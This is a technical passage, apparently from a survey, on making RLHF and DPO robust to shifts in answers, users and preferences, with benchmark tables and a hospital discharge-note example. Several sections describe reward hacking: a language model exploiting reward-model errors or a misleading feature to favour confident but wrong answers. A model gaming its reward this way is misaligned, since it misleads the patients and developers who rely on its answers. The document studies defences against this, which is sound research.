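Retraining the reward model after every update would take too long, so it is retrained after every 100,000 training samples. After each retraining, the divergence penalty is measured from the language model at that point instead of the original one. The table shows how often a judge preferred the final model's answer to a reference answer.

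| Task | Base model | Ordinary RLHF | With two corrections of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The judge was a larger reward model, used instead of people. It had also labelled the training comparisons, so the covariate-shift assumption held by construction. With GPT-4.1 Nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In one timed run, the method took 19% longer than ordinary RLHF.

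The weights may account for little of the improvement. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary RLHF had a win rate of 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the penalty while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. The remaining 4.2 points are not much more than the variation between random seeds. The ablations don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would isolate the effect of the weighting. Better evidence for the weights comes from a two-dimensional toy problem in which Ackermann and colleagues used them without flattening. Ordinary RLHF stalled there, while the corrected version came close to the best solution in three rounds.

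More recent papers follow the drift in other ways. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves the reward model on the language model's new answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the language model's changing internal states. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) splits the shift into a part due to prompts and a part due to answers, and measures the shift with a chi-square divergence.

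*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies worst-case reasoning to the same problem. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more probable if it scores above the average of several sampled answers, and less probable if it scores below. If an error in the reward model moves an answer to the wrong side of that average, training changes the answer's probability in the wrong direction. The method's adversary changes the parameters in the last layer of the reward model instead of the data distribution.

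For each answer, the method computes the smallest such change, $\Delta$, that would flip the sign. $\Delta$ is the answer's distance from the average score divided by the distance of its internal features from the average features. The method multiplies the answer's update by $1-\epsilon/\Delta$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the change it guards against. If an answer scores 0.2 above average and its features are at distance 2, $\Delta$ is 0.1, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 halves the update. An answer that scores 1 above average at the same distance keeps 90% of its update. If $\epsilon$ exceeds $\Delta$, the update reverses. The method had the highest win rate in most of the tests on summaries and chat, and it needs neither the old comparisons nor the original model's probabilities.

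### Users who want something else

No language model outputs the probability of a future user. Worst-case versions of preference training try to prepare for a range of users, and most of them build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, DPO defines the margin

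$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

and minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(m)$. The margin plays the part of the score difference, and $\beta$ is the strength of the divergence penalty.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average loss with the highest average loss over an ambiguity set around the joint distribution of prompts, answer pairs and choices. As in other worst-case training, the Kullback–Leibler version gives more weight to comparisons with high losses, and the Wasserstein version adds a penalty on how steeply the loss changes.

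Suppose the hospital now offers only a brief and a detailed note. All younger patients prefer the brief one, all older patients prefer the detailed one, and 20% of the patients in the comparisons are older. If the model isn't given patients' ages, ordinary DPO fits an 80% preference for brief notes. Worst-case training over a Kullback–Leibler set that lets the share of older patients reach 40% lowers this to 60%.

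Patients may hardly notice the difference between ordinary DPO and the worst-case version. If the original model writes both notes equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model writes the brief one 80% of the time with ordinary DPO and 60% with the worst-case version. With $\beta=0.1$, the value that worked best for DPO in Ackermann and colleagues' tests, the odds are raised to the tenth power, so the model writes the brief note practically always with ordinary DPO and 98% of the time with the worst-case version.

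The theoretical guarantees are also limited. The Wasserstein penalty approximates a ball whose radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so it guards against sampling error but not against a lasting change in users. Xu and colleagues' bound on the error of the learned parameters shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ for both sets, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap.

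In their most direct test, they simulated preferences by mixing a fear score with an anger score, then trained on one mixture and evaluated on others. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture but got much worse as the weight moved toward anger, while both worst-case versions stayed stable.

They also report large gains on a public leaderboard that tests skills such as following instructions and solving maths problems. With the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1, the Kullback–Leibler version raised the instruction score from 62% to as much as 75% and the maths score from 3% to as much as 24%. These tests don't measure whether different users are satisfied, and the baseline may have been weak. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same base model with ordinary DPO, using preferences from the same reward model, and it scored 75.4% on instructions and 19.5% on maths. The two training set-ups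 differed in other ways, but much of the gain could come from correcting a poor DPO run.

Developers who know which groups of users matter can use those groups directly in training. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) applies group DRO to the DPO loss. The method also includes the group's name in the prompt, so the hospital's model could write brief notes for younger patients and detailed ones for older patients. The only remaining trade-off between groups comes from the shared model's limited capacity, but the developer has to know each user's group when the model is in use.

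Ramesh and colleagues tested a version with squared loss on opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to prefer a country's most common answer to another answer chosen at random. Averaged over five runs, the group method had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary version. It gave more weight to the two countries on which the model was weakest before preference training.

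In simulations with two groups that differed only in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size did nearly as well as this adaptive weighting. When the groups had equal sizes but one was harder to learn, the inverse-size weights were all equal and only the adaptive method helped. In a few settings, its squared-loss version overfitted and led to worse answers than ordinary training. Ramesh and colleagues concede that the method offers little when groups are balanced and similarly difficult.

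Jian and Yang combine three ambiguity sets, each with its own radius. The first changes the shares of the groups, and the second moves the prompts slightly in the model's internal representation. The third lets an adversary reverse each recorded choice with a probability of up to $\rho$. For a positive margin, this changes the loss to

$$(1-\rho)\big(-\log\sigma(m)\big)+\rho\big(-\log\sigma(-m)\big)=-\log\sigma(m)+\rho\,m$$

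which is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. With $\rho=5\%$, the model stops at a margin of 2.9, whereas ordinary DPO keeps increasing the margin of a comparison that nothing contradicts.

They tested this on three simulated shifts: a change in the mix of six clusters, synonym substitutions in the prompts, and a change in the mix of two reward functions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in predicting preferences.

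| Shift | Qwen 0.5B: DPO | Qwen 0.5B: Wasserstein DPO | Qwen 0.5B: TPO | LLaMA 1B: DPO | LLaMA 1B: Wasserstein DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 84.1% | 85.1% | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| Group shares | 76.2% | 78.9% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 80.9% |
| Prompts | 77.0% | 82.2% | 82.6% | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| Preferences | 78.2% | 81.5% | 82.3% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| All three | 76.4% | 78.8% | 79.9% | 82.6% | 81.2% |

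Xu and colleagues' Wasserstein method beat ordinary DPO in every comparison on the smaller model but did worse in four of five on the larger one. Its biggest gain on the smaller model came when there was no distribution shift, so the penalty probably acted mainly as a regulariser. TPO had the highest average accuracy in every condition on both models.

When preferences change gradually, old comparisons give some information about the direction of change. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes work in which giving exponentially less weight to older comparisons kept the loss from drift bounded, while standard DPO degraded. This is importance weighting toward a target guessed by assuming that next year's users will resemble this year's.

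### What each method leaves fixed

| Method | What may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted reward model | The answers | The prompts, and people's choice between any two given answers |
| DPO with a Kullback–Leibler set | How common each recorded comparison is | The recorded comparisons themselves |
| Group method | The shares of the groups | What each group asks and prefers |
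| TPO | Group shares, prompts and a fraction of the choices | The pairs of answers |

The Kullback–Leibler set can also include drift in the answers, since the drifted comparisons are a reweighting of the old ones, but in practice the radius would have to be far too large. Ackermann and colleagues' charts show divergences from the original model in the tens. With their 278,496 comparisons, a radius of 12.5 already lets the adversary put all the weight on a single comparison. A developer who can compute the weights for the new answers has no reason to guard against every other reweighting.

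None of these methods corrects an error shared by all the comparisons. Suppose some discharge notes give the wrong dose of a drug, and patients, who can't check it, always prefer the note that sounds more confident. Importance weighting doesn't change which notes patients preferred, so it only makes the reward model better at predicting the same mistake on new notes. The Kullback–Leibler adversary and the group method don't help either, because the cautious, correct note wins in no comparison and no group prefers it.

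Reversing some choices weakens the model's preference for the wrong note but never makes it favour the correct one. For any radius $\rho$ below one half, the best margin still favours the wrong note, and above one half it favours neither. Training several reward models and trusting only what they agree on has the same weakness, because, as Ono and colleagues point out, a language model can still exploit a misleading feature that all of them reward.

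*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels as a limitation of worst-case DPO. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in human preferences. More comparisons from the same patients would not reveal the wrong doses. To find them, the hospital needs judges who can check doses, such as pharmacists.
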